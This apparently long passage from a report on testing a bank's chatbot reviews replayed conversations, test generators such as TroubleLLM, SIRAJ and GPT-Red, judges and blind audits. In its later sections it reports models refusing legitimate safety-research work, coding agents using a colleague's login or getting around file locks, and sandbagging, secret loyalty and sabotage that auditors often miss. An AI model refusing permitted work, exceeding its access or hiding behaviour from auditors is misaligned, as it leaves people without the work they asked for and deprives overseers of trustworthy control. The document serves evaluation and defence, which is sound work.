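A replayed conversation should arouse less suspicion because a real person wrote the user's side of it, but the earlier replies came from another model. In a 2025 version of the method, Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed replacing the last reply. Li and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't remove the traces of the original model. Every model they used as a judge rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models, even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

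The identity of the original model explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. This modest effect doesn't show that models recognize replays or behave differently in them. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models. OpenAI can easily do this, but a bank that switches suppliers won't have such conversations, at least at first.

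A replay is also limited in length because the customer's next message was an answer to the old chatbot. If the new chatbot asks a different question, her recorded answer no longer fits, and the bank has to stop there or have a model play the customer. Replays are therefore better at finding a bad reply than a conversation that slowly goes wrong because of the new chatbot's earlier replies.

OpenAI now uses both fixed tests and deployment simulation. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. It puts deployment simulation under a separate heading, with the monitoring of models during training and internal use.

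### Whose conversations?

Most outsiders can't access users' conversations with OpenAI's models. The best-known public substitute is *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People could use the chatbots for free if they agreed to share what they typed.

OpenAI checked predictions based on WildChat against its private data, and found that the results held even though the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. This is encouraging for independent auditors, who could test a new model without asking its developer for data. The predictions were worse where use had changed most, especially for technical misbehaviour and for agents that carry out tasks.

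WildChat's users aren't typical either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, so the users were probably more technical than average, and that a few heavy users dominate the dataset. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample, but not when they took only one conversation from each internet address. If a bank tested its mortgage chatbot on unfiltered WildChat conversations, many of the tests would be requests for fiction.

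Its own records would suit it much better, but they raise a privacy problem. WildChat's makers removed personal information with an automatic tool before releasing the data, yet Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detector and it flagged personal information in over 70% of the queries they studied. That figure overstates the problem, because the detector also counts the names of organisations and possibly fictional people, and it mistook some computer code for web addresses. But one flagged string was a real passport number, and almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as sex or drug use, that a search for names and numbers wouldn't catch.

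Mortgage conversations contain private details such as salaries, debts and divorces. The bank could keep replays inside its own systems, but then outsiders would have to trust its results without checking them. It could remove the personal details first, but that might also remove what causes the failure. If an automatic tool replaces the customer's name and deletes Lagos, the replay no longer contains the details that would lead the new chatbot to treat the customer with suspicion.

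### What the records leave out

Records of past conversations include only people who used the old chatbot. People it put off may have left after one message, and those who never trusted it enough to try it don't appear at all. A bank launching its first chatbot has no such records to replay. It could use questions from its call centre, though people may well tell a human adviser different things than they would tell a chatbot.

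Samples of real conversations can also miss rare and severe misuse. If somebody tries a particular fraud once in ten million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of including even one attempt. Fraudsters also change their methods when a new model makes new ones possible, and records of their old attempts won't include those methods. To find such misuse, a determined human attacker or a search such as GPT-Red's is more useful than conversations with any number of ordinary customers.

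New abilities cause the same problem even when no one has bad intent. Suppose the old chatbot could only answer questions, and the new one can read a bank statement and pick out the deposits that need explaining. None of last year's customers uploaded a statement, because the old chatbot couldn't accept one. If the new chatbot flags some deposits because of the sender's name, the bank could replay every conversation it has and never see this happen.

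## Does special training give better control?

In *TroubleLLM* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained a model to follow conditions because they thought a general model wouldn't follow them well enough. They compared it with the ChatGPT of the time, using automatic scores and then three human annotators. Ugarte and colleagues, who built ASTRAL, argued instead that a few examples in the instructions make special training largely unnecessary.

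| Condition and method | TroubleLLM | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword, automatic | 0.746 | 0.700 |
| Style, automatic (gender prompts) | 0.482 | 0.468 |
| Keyword, human | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Topic, human | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Style, human | 0.73 | 0.65 |

TroubleLLM came out ahead every time, but never by much. If a score of 0.83 means that 83% of the prompts met the condition, we can work out how many prompts it takes to distinguish gaps like these from luck. For two models with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual 5% standard requires roughly

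$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts from each. That is about 1,300 for the human keyword scores, 900 for topic and 255 for style. The three annotators would have had to read some 2,600 prompts to settle the keyword comparison alone.

The keyword gap between TroubleLLM and ChatGPT hardly matters, even if it is real, because a program can discard any prompt that lacks the keyword. If the automatic scores are also read as shares of prompts, a tester who wants 1,000 prompts with the right keyword needs about 1,340 drafts from TroubleLLM or 1,430 from ChatGPT. At the price Lu and colleagues paid for their POLARIS prompts, the 90 or so extra drafts would cost about 20 cents.

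The gap in style is more interesting, because a program can't filter for a manipulation as easily. If training on thousands of examples improves any kind of control, it should improve control of style.

### What the scores capture

Keyword overlap shows only whether the requested words appear in the prompt, not whether they matter to it. For example, a question about parking near a mosque contains the keyword "mosque" but doesn't test anything about lending.

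The automatic style score relies on clustering, in which a program groups similar texts. The program may group prompts because they share a style, but also because they share a subject or a turn of phrase. The same confusion between style and content makes examples a risky way to specify a manipulation.

Xu and colleagues measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is built on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for a set of prompts $V$:

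$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{Unif}(V)}\big[\text{BLEU}(t,\; V \setminus \{t\})\big].$$

The score is the average overlap between each prompt and all the others. A lower score means more varied wording. The score also depends on the size of the set, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size. The same paper therefore averages over 100 random samples.

Varied wording is a poor guide to the variety of failures a set of tests can find. The bank's paired applications differ only in the name, so Self-BLEU would score each pair as almost pure repetition, yet the bank needs them to test for discrimination. Conversely, a hundred differently worded prompts can all exploit the same weakness. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that the popular measures compare either words or embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), and instead rewards its own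 generator for varying the goals of its attacks. Sorokin and colleagues cluster failures by reply as well as prompt. This is an improvement because the failure is in the reply, though two replies can still differ in wording and be wrong for the same reason.

Xu and colleagues measured effectiveness with a toxicity score. The full TroubleLLM scored 9.60, and a version trained without the ranking scored 8.28, about 14% lower. This supports the idea that the reversed formula in their paper is only a misprint, since a ranking that favoured agreement between the two chatbots should have made the generator worse. The ranking does seem to help provoke toxic text, but toxicity classifiers react to insults, threats and slurs, so they would not flag a chatbot that politely quotes the mosque's treasurer a higher rate.

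Xu and colleagues also report that TroubleLLM's prompts were better overall than those from existing sources, including SafetyPrompts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because TroubleLLM learned from SafetyPrompts and its training favoured the prompts that ranked highest. Its prompts should therefore be better than the average prompt in that collection.

None of these experiments tested whether TroubleLLM finds unknown failures. To test that, someone would have to run both generators on a chatbot with a fault outside the 13 headings and see which one's prompts exposed the fault.

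### What makes a prompt usable

A prompt can meet its condition and still be useless. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) offers a rubric for grading test prompts before anyone sends them to a model. A high-quality prompt has most of these qualities: it clearly targets the risk it is filed under, it is detailed and difficult enough that a judge can tell from the reply whether the model complied, it resembles something a real user would type or has value as an attack, and it separates safer models from less safe ones. An acceptable prompt is relevant and realistic but has a flaw or two, such as being too simple. A poor prompt is incomplete, implausible, too broad, too easy or filed under the wrong risk, and the tester has to rewrite it, perhaps as a conversation of two to four turns.

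Here is how three invented prompts might fare if the bank asked for the keyword "mosque" and wanted to test for religious discrimination:

| What the customer asks | Has the keyword | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Can a mosque open a bank account? | Yes | Poor: too easy |
| Does my allowance as treasurer of a mosque count as income? | Yes | High |
| My imam has offered to confirm my address. Will you accept his letter? | No | High |

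On a keyword score, the first two would be equally good and the third would fail. The rubric would pick out the two that can show something about the chatbot.

The rubric suits people who compare models better than it suits the bank. It marks down a prompt that every decent model handles correctly, because that prompt doesn't distinguish between them. But the bank wants to know whether its own chatbot is fit for customers, and if the chatbot fails an easy question, the bank should find out before launch.

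### When success rates are comparable

Another way to compare generators is to count how many failures their prompts cause. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another, a comparison that no sample size can make valid.

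Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily a comparison can mislead when one method gets more tries than another. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per prompt and compared them with plain prompts that got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries too, on a small Llama 2 model with its randomness turned up, and 83% of them worked at least once. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but many of those jailbreaks may be no better than asking repeatedly.

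Comparing generators by the failures they cause can mislead, because each generator writes different prompts. Suppose two generators are each asked for 1,000 prompts about religion and lending, and on-topic prompts cause a failure 10% of the time while off-topic prompts cause one 30% of the time. The generator that strays from the subject more often would be expected to cause more failures.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
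|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the subject | 950 | 700 |
| Failures from these | 95 | 70 |
| Failures from the rest | 15 | 90 |
| Attack success rate | 11% | 16% |

B has the higher success rate because it follows instructions less well. The bank should count only the prompts that met their conditions. By that count, A found more of what it was asked to find.

### A trained model against a well-instructed one

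Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, make a more careful comparison than *TroubleLLM* does. They tested AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software. Each test starts with a category of risk, a specific harmful outcome and the sequence of tool calls that should lead to it. The generator gets three attempts to reword the test so that the agent gives in. It can't change any of those elements, so they work as conditions, though the paper doesn't call them that.

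The general model was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and the trained generator was Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,950 of DeepSeek-R1's successful attacks and then with reinforcement learning. They also tried better instructions, telling a model to reason in four steps: understand the test, work out why earlier attempts failed, choose a strategy and plan how to apply it. The table gives average success rates across five set-ups, counting only tests that the agent had refused at first.

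| Generator | Plain instructions | Four-step instructions | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 50.7% | – |

Training doubled the small model's success rate. The trained model scored 6 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with plain instructions, but only half a point higher once DeepSeek-R1 was given the four steps. The half-point lead is best read as a tie, because it amounts to fewer than two of the 384 tests, and the automated judge disagreed with people on 6 of the 100 cases they checked.

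This should make us more suspicious of TroubleLLM's lead, since any comparison between a trained model and an instructed one depends partly on how well the instructions are written. TroubleLLM beat ChatGPT by three to eight points with the human annotators, and better instructions alone gained DeepSeek-R1 more than five. The two studies measure different things, so this is only a hint.

The trained model also did slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1 on agents whose tools were all absent from its training. An agent at a bank with unusual software would be one example.

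Training can also favor success over control. Zhou and colleagues rewarded the generator for keeping to its assignment, but a test received at most 0.4 for keeping every assigned element and 1 for a successful attack. A successful attack that strayed from the assignment would therefore score higher than a failed one that followed it.

OpenAI's GPT-Red provides the best recent evidence that special training helps. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI tested GPT-Red and an instructed GPT-5.5 on ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. In each, the model had to make a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 Mini leak data. GPT-Red succeeded more often and used fewer tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Leaked data is easier to verify than a biased tone, so judge errors are less of a worry here.

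But ten scenarios with the same kind of goal are a narrow test, and nobody asked either model for a particular topic or style. The result shows that training makes a model a better attacker, but it doesn't show whether training also makes the model better at writing the prompt the tester asked for.

### How well general models follow conditions now

The version of ChatGPT that TroubleLLM beat is long out of date. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured how well recent models follow 21 kinds of constraint. All of them were nearly perfect on broad constraints on meaning and style, such as having a clear purpose or using positive language. They did much worse when the text had to fall within a particular band on a reading-ease scale, where their scores ranged from 0.80 down to 0.42. The bank might have this problem if it wanted questions from customers who write very simply, although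 a program can measure reading ease and discard the questions that fall outside the band.

General models can also write decent tests. Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to write requests to a car's navigation system that combined conditions such as cuisine, price, politeness and slang. Two outside experts reviewed 50 of them and judged 93.5% valid on average. For requests to control windows, lights and heating, the figure was 96%. These weren't safety prompts, but the instructed model in AART did about as well with regions and harmful activities.

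Training improves control most over the conditions it includes, and models find unfamiliar conditions harder. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with constraints that a program can check. Models scored much lower on it than on an older benchmark of the same design, and the paper concludes that most of them had overfitted to the older constraints. This problem affects specially trained models as well as general ones. TroubleLLM was trained on 13 headings, and the trained model in *SIRAJ* lost its lead on tools that weren't in its training data.

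A generator can also follow every instruction and still produce a lopsided set of tests. In *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026), a language model without further guidance wrote tests for smart-home software that missed 20% of the functions that matter for safety. It kept returning to the most likely sequences of actions. A program that systematically worked through the possible combinations did better. The bank can get much of the same benefit by giving the generator a list of loans and applicants to cover, instead of just asking for a thousand varied cases.

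The case for special training as a way to improve control is weak. A current general model with careful instructions and a filter can probably meet keyword and topic conditions at least as well as TroubleLLM did. The most likely exception is styles of manipulation, because TroubleLLM's lead was largest there and a filter helps least.

### Refusals

A general model may decline to write the tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to help with simulated safety research, including generating training data and choosing monitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused, especially when the research would make models less inclined to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

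The researchers also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text because it described the test scenarios. It also refused to help edit transcripts to make models report being in real use during a test. It agreed after a researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused. Souly and colleagues call these refusals rare.

Elsewhere, refusals were rare. *PentestEval* (2025) had models write and revise exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and counted 6 refusals in 648 runs. The researchers reran those 6.

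The stated purpose of a request can make a large difference to how often a model refuses it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked models to run experiments that might raise concerns about the welfare of the AI systems being tested. In one experiment, Claude refused 15% to 17% of the time, but 51% when the user said the request wasn't for research. The rate for Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 13–18% to 55%. Writing mortgage questions is a very different task, but a tester loses nothing by explaining what the prompts are for.

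Refusals are probably a minor problem for the bank, since most of its prompts are ordinary questions from customers. They matter more to someone who needs openly harmful requests. A model that refuses 2% of a grid overall may refuse nearly everything in the cells about the worst crimes, so the tester should count refusals separately for each condition.

Special training can stop a model from refusing to write safety tests, but refusal is a poor reason to train one because testers can choose an existing model that refuses less. Lu and colleagues did this for POLARIS. Sorokin and colleagues used an open model, Dolphin 3, to write their safety prompts and GPT-4o-mini for everything else, including the judging.

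### Cost

Training makes the most sense as a way to save money on a very large number of tests. The trained model in *SIRAJ* wrote about 3,000 tokens per test, compared with around 9,000 for DeepSeek-R1 with the four-step instructions, and a model with 8 billion parameters is also far cheaper to run per token. A company that attacks its agents every night could save a lot, but it would have to pay for the training first. To collect the training examples, Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 make up to three attempts at each of 9,600 tests.

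At POLARIS's price, a thousand prompts from a general model cost about $2.40. A trained generator could save the bank at most that much per thousand, even if it ran for free, and the bank would have to retrain it whenever its products changed enough.

GPT-Red is at the other extreme because of the computing power it took to train, but OpenAI can also use its attacks to train other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on those attacks, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark as the company's best model from four months earlier. A bank that rents its chatbot from a supplier can't train it on attacks. The bank can't use GPT-Red either, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as an internal system. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models because it has learned malicious behaviour, and anyone who trains a strong attacker has a similar duty to guard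 it.

For most testers, checking the results takes more work than generating the prompts. In the LEST study, three researchers had to read 312 apparent failures to confirm 19, and they would still have had to do so with a better generator.

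## When does focused testing find more, and what does it miss?

The bank must still choose between focused testing and spreading its prompts over everything customers ask, whichever generator it uses. Software testers have debated a version of this choice since the 1970s, and most of their mathematics also applies to chatbots.

### Classes or chance

Some testers divide the possible inputs into classes, such as mortgage applications from one person and from two, and take a few tests from each. Others draw tests at random from all the inputs. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute over random testing to two books from the late 1970s. One called it "probably the poorest" way to choose tests, while the other recommended it for the final stage of testing a program.

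In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with testing by classes, using equal numbers of tests. They found that classes were only slightly better, even though they let the tester use what she knows about the program and make sure that no function goes untested. Random testing could therefore be more efficient if the classes took a lot of work to draw up. Hamlet and Taylor found this result hard to believe, so they varied the conditions, and in 1990 they reported much the same result.

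Weyuker and Jeng explained it in 1991 with a formal model. If a share $\theta$ of all inputs cause a failure, the chance that $n$ random tests find at least one failure is

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

Now divide the inputs into $k$ classes, where class $i$ has failure rate $\theta_i$ and gets $n_i$ tests. The chance becomes

$$P_{\text{classes}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

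Dividing inputs into classes and testing each class finds more failures than random testing when one class contains a high concentration of failures and gets plenty of tests. It finds fewer, sometimes far fewer, when the failures are in classes that get few tests. In the ideal case, either every input in a class fails or none does, so one test per class is enough. Weyuker and Jeng considered this extremely unusual, and it's even less likely with chatbots. ASTRAL, for example, puts three prompts in each of its 420 cells. If the prompts in a cell draw a bad reply 2% of the time, three prompts have about a 6% chance of finding one.

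A tester who doesn't know where the failures are can give each class of inputs tests in proportion to its size. This never does worse than random testing, and Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. When the numbers don't divide evenly, the tester can give each class one test, then keep adding tests to whichever class has had the smallest share of its inputs tested. The gain is usually modest. In a study of published programs with faults added on purpose, one version of this method beat random testing by about 7.5% on average.

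A tester who knows roughly which classes fail most can try to find more failures by sampling classes with higher failure rates more heavily. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) calls this rule "follow the crowd". It also never does worse than random testing, and the tester needs to know only how the classes rank by failure rate.

*PSALM* (2025) adapts proportional sampling to metamorphic testing and proves that the adapted method is never worse than random selection. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks how several outputs relate to one another, as with the bank's paired applications.

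### Two regions

An invented example shows what the bank gains and loses by focusing. Region A contains the questions its specification covers. They make up 10% of what customers ask, and the chatbot fails on 2% of them. Region B is everything else, which makes up 90% of use and fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

$$0.1\times 0.02 + 0.9\times 0.001 = 0.0029.$$

The bank can afford 200 tests.

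| Where the 200 tests go | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of finding one in B |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 98.2% | 0% |
| 100 in A, 100 drawn from use | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| 20 in A, 180 in B (proportional) | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| All drawn from use at random | 44.1% | 16.5% |

If the bank tests only A, it will almost certainly find a failure, but it can't find any in B. B accounts for 0.0009 of the 0.0029 failure rate, or 31% of the failures customers would meet. If the bank fixed everything in A, failures would fall from 29 to 9 per 10,000 questions. The focused tests would then find no failures, however many times the bank ran them.

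Sampling from use can find failures in B, but slowly. The bank needs 149 tests in A for a 95% chance of finding a failure there, and about 3,300 draws from use for the same chance of finding one in B. This suggests testing A first, then shifting more tests to random draws once those in A find no failures. The mixed strategy in the table is a reasonable compromise for a bank that gets only one round of testing.

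Putting every test in A beats random sampling at finding a first failure only if A fails more often than B. Suppose the bank's lawyers worried about the wrong subject, and A fails 0.05% of the time. Then 200 tests in A have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 17.3% for random draws.

The table also gives every failure equal weight. With all 200 tests in A, the bank should expect about four failures, but they could be four instances of one failure mode. Leung and colleagues proposed counting distinct failures instead, but they meant distinct inputs, so two wordings of the same question would still count as two. The formulas also don't account for how bad a failure is. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who object to choosing tests by how often their inputs occur in use, because a program also has to cope with rare events. Failing on a fraudster's question might matter more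 than giving the wrong opening hours a hundred times, even if only one question in a million is of that kind.

Focused tests can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether three coding agents would go beyond what the user had asked for. The agents' average scores on a general scale from 1 to 10 were almost the same, between 1.38 and 1.53, but each agent did worst in a different situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login when its own failed, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a file lock, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked a question. A tester who specified just one of these situations would have found a weakness in one agent and misjudged the other two.

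### Sycophancy before and after it had a test

Region B represents prompts that the generator never writes. A test can also miss a failure even when its prompt produces a bad reply, because nobody told the judge to look for that kind of failure.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the clearest real case of a failure that focused testing missed, since the company had no test for sycophancy. Some replies in its other tests may well have been flattering, but a judge checking for dangerous advice or wrong answers would have had no reason to mark them down.

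Once testers have named a failure, they can write a specification for it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this for sycophancy at Meta. They wrote 3,298 prompts covering 210 combinations of the subject of the user's claim, the pressure the user applies, what is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. Because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right, the judge assesses whether the user's claim holds up before it classifies the reply. In a check of 299 replies, the judge matched the majority human label 92% of the time.

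Even in this careful grid, the prompts often match their labels only loosely. Two other models examined 210 of the prompts without seeing the labels. Both found the intended kind of pressure in 76% of them, but both judged it to be the main kind in only 23%.

The study also found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A generator could easily leave out these profiles and write only bare questions, which would miss the increase. The bank's chatbot probably reads the customer's file before it answers, so its test prompts should include files too.

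### What the judge can see

Asking the judge the right question doesn't help if it isn't given the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a price range.

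Using a better model as the judge didn't make up for withholding the source material. Kumar and colleagues compared three models whose prices differed at least tenfold, using a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found almost as many errors as it did with the whole text.

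The bank's judge therefore needs the relevant part of the lending policy. If the chatbot politely tells a nurse that the bank never counts overtime as income, only a judge that has the policy can check whether this is true. Acting on complaints from a judge that lacks the evidence can make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, a system that revised its answers to satisfy a judge that wasn't given the instructions went from meeting 84% of the requirements to meeting 70%.

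Finance may be especially hard for automated judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Gehrmann and colleagues found something similar with guardrails. A bank that relies on a general safety judge could therefore write excellent test prompts about mortgages and still miss many of the failures they cause.

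One partial remedy is to use a broad judge alongside the narrow ones. Lim and Neo used a separate judge for each named behaviour and another that scored how far the agent had strayed from the user's request in any way. The broad judge can catch behaviour nobody listed, as long as it departs from that request.

### Long conversations and tools

Some failures appear only after more than one message. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a model play a user who keeps pressing for something harmful. They tested three open models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. The models' first replies were safe 85% to 100% of the time. This fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply, and to 15% to 44% by the fifty-first.

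That is a huge drop, but few mortgage customers argue with a chatbot for fifty rounds about something it has refused to do. A single classifier also judged every reply, and nobody checked its verdicts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found a much smaller rise in failures in tests of AI agents. When the researchers extended the same scenarios from 4 turns to 10, the share with an unsafe outcome rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. Most of the extra failures were in a category designed to capture errors that build up over many steps, where the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. How much a bank misses by testing single messages probably depends on which failures it cares about, and small mistakes are quite likely to build up slowly in a long mortgage application.

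When models can use tools, they can also fail in ways that depend on what happened earlier. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that can change files, messages and databases over conversations averaging 14.7 turns. In some scenarios, an action is allowed at the start but forbidden later, perhaps because a permission has expired. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Some unsafe actions came only after several safe steps.

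Suppose a customer lets her brother discuss her mortgage application, then withdraws her permission. If the chatbot answers his next question, it breaks the rules, although the same reply would have been fine before she withdrew it. No single prompt can test this, and a judge that reads only the last reply can't catch it. Asif and colleagues check the record of what the agent did as well as what it said. The bank should do the same, because a chatbot can say it has removed the brother's access when it hasn't.

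### Planted failures

It is hard to measure how often testers miss unknown failures, because nobody knows how many there are. So researchers plant a failure in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

Results are encouraging when a model shows the behaviour fairly freely. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent built at Anthropic that probes a model broadly for anything odd. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. One of these was growing peppier as the conversation went on, which a test with one prompt and one reply could not have revealed. Bloom, which was given a description of each quirk, succeeded on 9 out of 10. The two experiments measured success differently, so the gap between 7 and 9 is only a rough guide to how much knowing the target helps. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and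 colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and didn't accuse either of two harmless ones.

Auditors do much worse when the behaviour is narrow or someone has hidden it. In Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the planted failure was a bias towards one politician that appeared only in particular circumstances, where the main models showed it about 70% of the time. Auditors tried five ways of questioning the models and detected the bias 0% of the time, even when they knew the circumstances. When they knew who the politician was but not the circumstances, they detected it between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the method. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their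 abilities. They classified one correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

Auditors can find more when they look beyond a model's replies. Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of blind audit in 2025. Lamerton and Roger report that in that study, simply asking the model about its hidden objective never worked under realistic conditions. Tools that examine a model's inner workings could recover the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that Anthropic's auditing agents also depended on such tools, and on searching the training data, to succeed at the same audit. A bank that rents its chatbot usually has access to neither the model's inner workings nor its training data.

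The chatbot's suspicion of foreign deposits falls somewhere between these cases. It should be easier to find than a secret loyalty because nobody has trained the chatbot to hide it, but it appears only when a customer brings up a certain subject. The bank can't use the detection rates above to estimate its own chance of finding it, because those rates depend on which behaviours the researchers planted and how well they hid them. For the same reason, it helps to compare methods on the same set of models. Anthropic released such a set, AuditBench, in 2026.

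### Widening the specification

Testing a specific topic where failures are suspected can take far fewer tests than sampling at random. Suppose 1% of customers' questions to a bank's chatbot are about foreign deposits, and the chatbot handles 5% of those badly. The bank would need to check about 6,000 customer questions chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these failures. If someone thought to test foreign deposits, about 60 prompts on that topic would give the same chance. Even a method that only suggests where to look is therefore worth trying.

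One way to find new subjects is to sort cases into an existing list of risks and study whatever doesn't fit. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) did this for AI agents in the workplace. The researchers started with 8,356 risk scenarios written by a model and added 222 real incidents and 11 documented agent failures. They matched each case to the closest category in a published list, grouped the leftovers into themes and reviewed the themes by hand. If a theme belonged under an existing category, they made it a subcategory; otherwise, they created a new category. The final list has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. The bank could sort its complaints and customer conversations the same way, and would probably learn most from those that fit no existing category.

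Weaver, a tool from 2023, has a language model propose concepts, rather than individual cases, that a tester may have overlooked. The tester then decides which to pursue. If the bank's tester typed in "deposit", a tool like this might suggest inheritances, wedding gifts, savings clubs and money from relatives abroad. This takes little effort, and a model trained on millions of pages about money will suggest things that a small team wouldn't think of. But the tester still has to recognise a good suggestion, and a list of concepts about deposits is unlikely to include a fault that comes from one model's training, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

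Anthropic has proposed abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of questions, rather than individual prompts, that reliably cause failures. A category is more useful to the bank than a prompt because it can go straight into the specification as a new line.

Petri goes further by letting an auditor model explore. The auditor takes instructions from the tester, invents a situation, plays the user and any software tools, and adapts to what the model under test does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript.

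The background material that Petri's auditors read can steer their exploration. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied this material and looked for three kinds of bad behaviour in coding agents. It made a consistent difference only for cheating on impossible tasks, where the difference was large. When the auditors could read records of how the agent had behaved on a benchmark for cheating, the average score in one set-up rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the increase remained when the auditors got only the benchmark's abstract, a single paragraph about how models cheat. Letting them browse a real software project lowered the score in two of the four set-ups, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3.

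Although these auditors already knew they were looking for cheating, one more paragraph about it changed the result. The increase also did not appear when the researchers framed the task differently. If Petri finds nothing wrong with the bank's chatbot, there may be no problem to find, or the instructions may have led Petri to miss one. The bank should therefore run Petri several times with very different instructions before drawing a conclusion.

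Situations that Petri generates can also look artificial. When Lim and Neo had a judge compare transcripts with real coding sessions, it picked Petri's as more realistic 29% of the time. The figure rose to 42% when the auditor took over partway through a real session, about the same as the 43% for untouched sessions. Taking over a session also avoids a limit of replaying conversations, because the auditor can respond to whatever the new model says.

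The bank could start an auditor from a real conversation about a deposit and have it continue for a few more messages. But Lim and Neo gave their auditor one narrow situation to steer each conversation towards, because this made it easier to tell whether the behaviour had occurred and to compare models. If the bank also uses narrow situations, its tests will resemble real use more closely but won't cover more of it. To find a failure nobody has named, the bank would have to leave the auditor's instructions open and accept that many of the conversations will reveal no failure.

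## Can the chance of an unseen failure be bounded?

When the bank stops testing, it wants to know how likely the next customer is to run into a new kind of failure. The use distribution is the mix of inputs the chatbot will receive after release. The unseen-failure probability is the chance that the next input from this mix produces a failure mode that no test has shown. The bank can estimate this total from the failures it has seen, even though it can't add up the probabilities of the unseen ones directly.

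### Failures that turned up once

The estimate comes from counting species. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species she hasn't caught. That chance is probably small if she has caught nearly every species in her collection many times, and larger if she has caught many of them only once.

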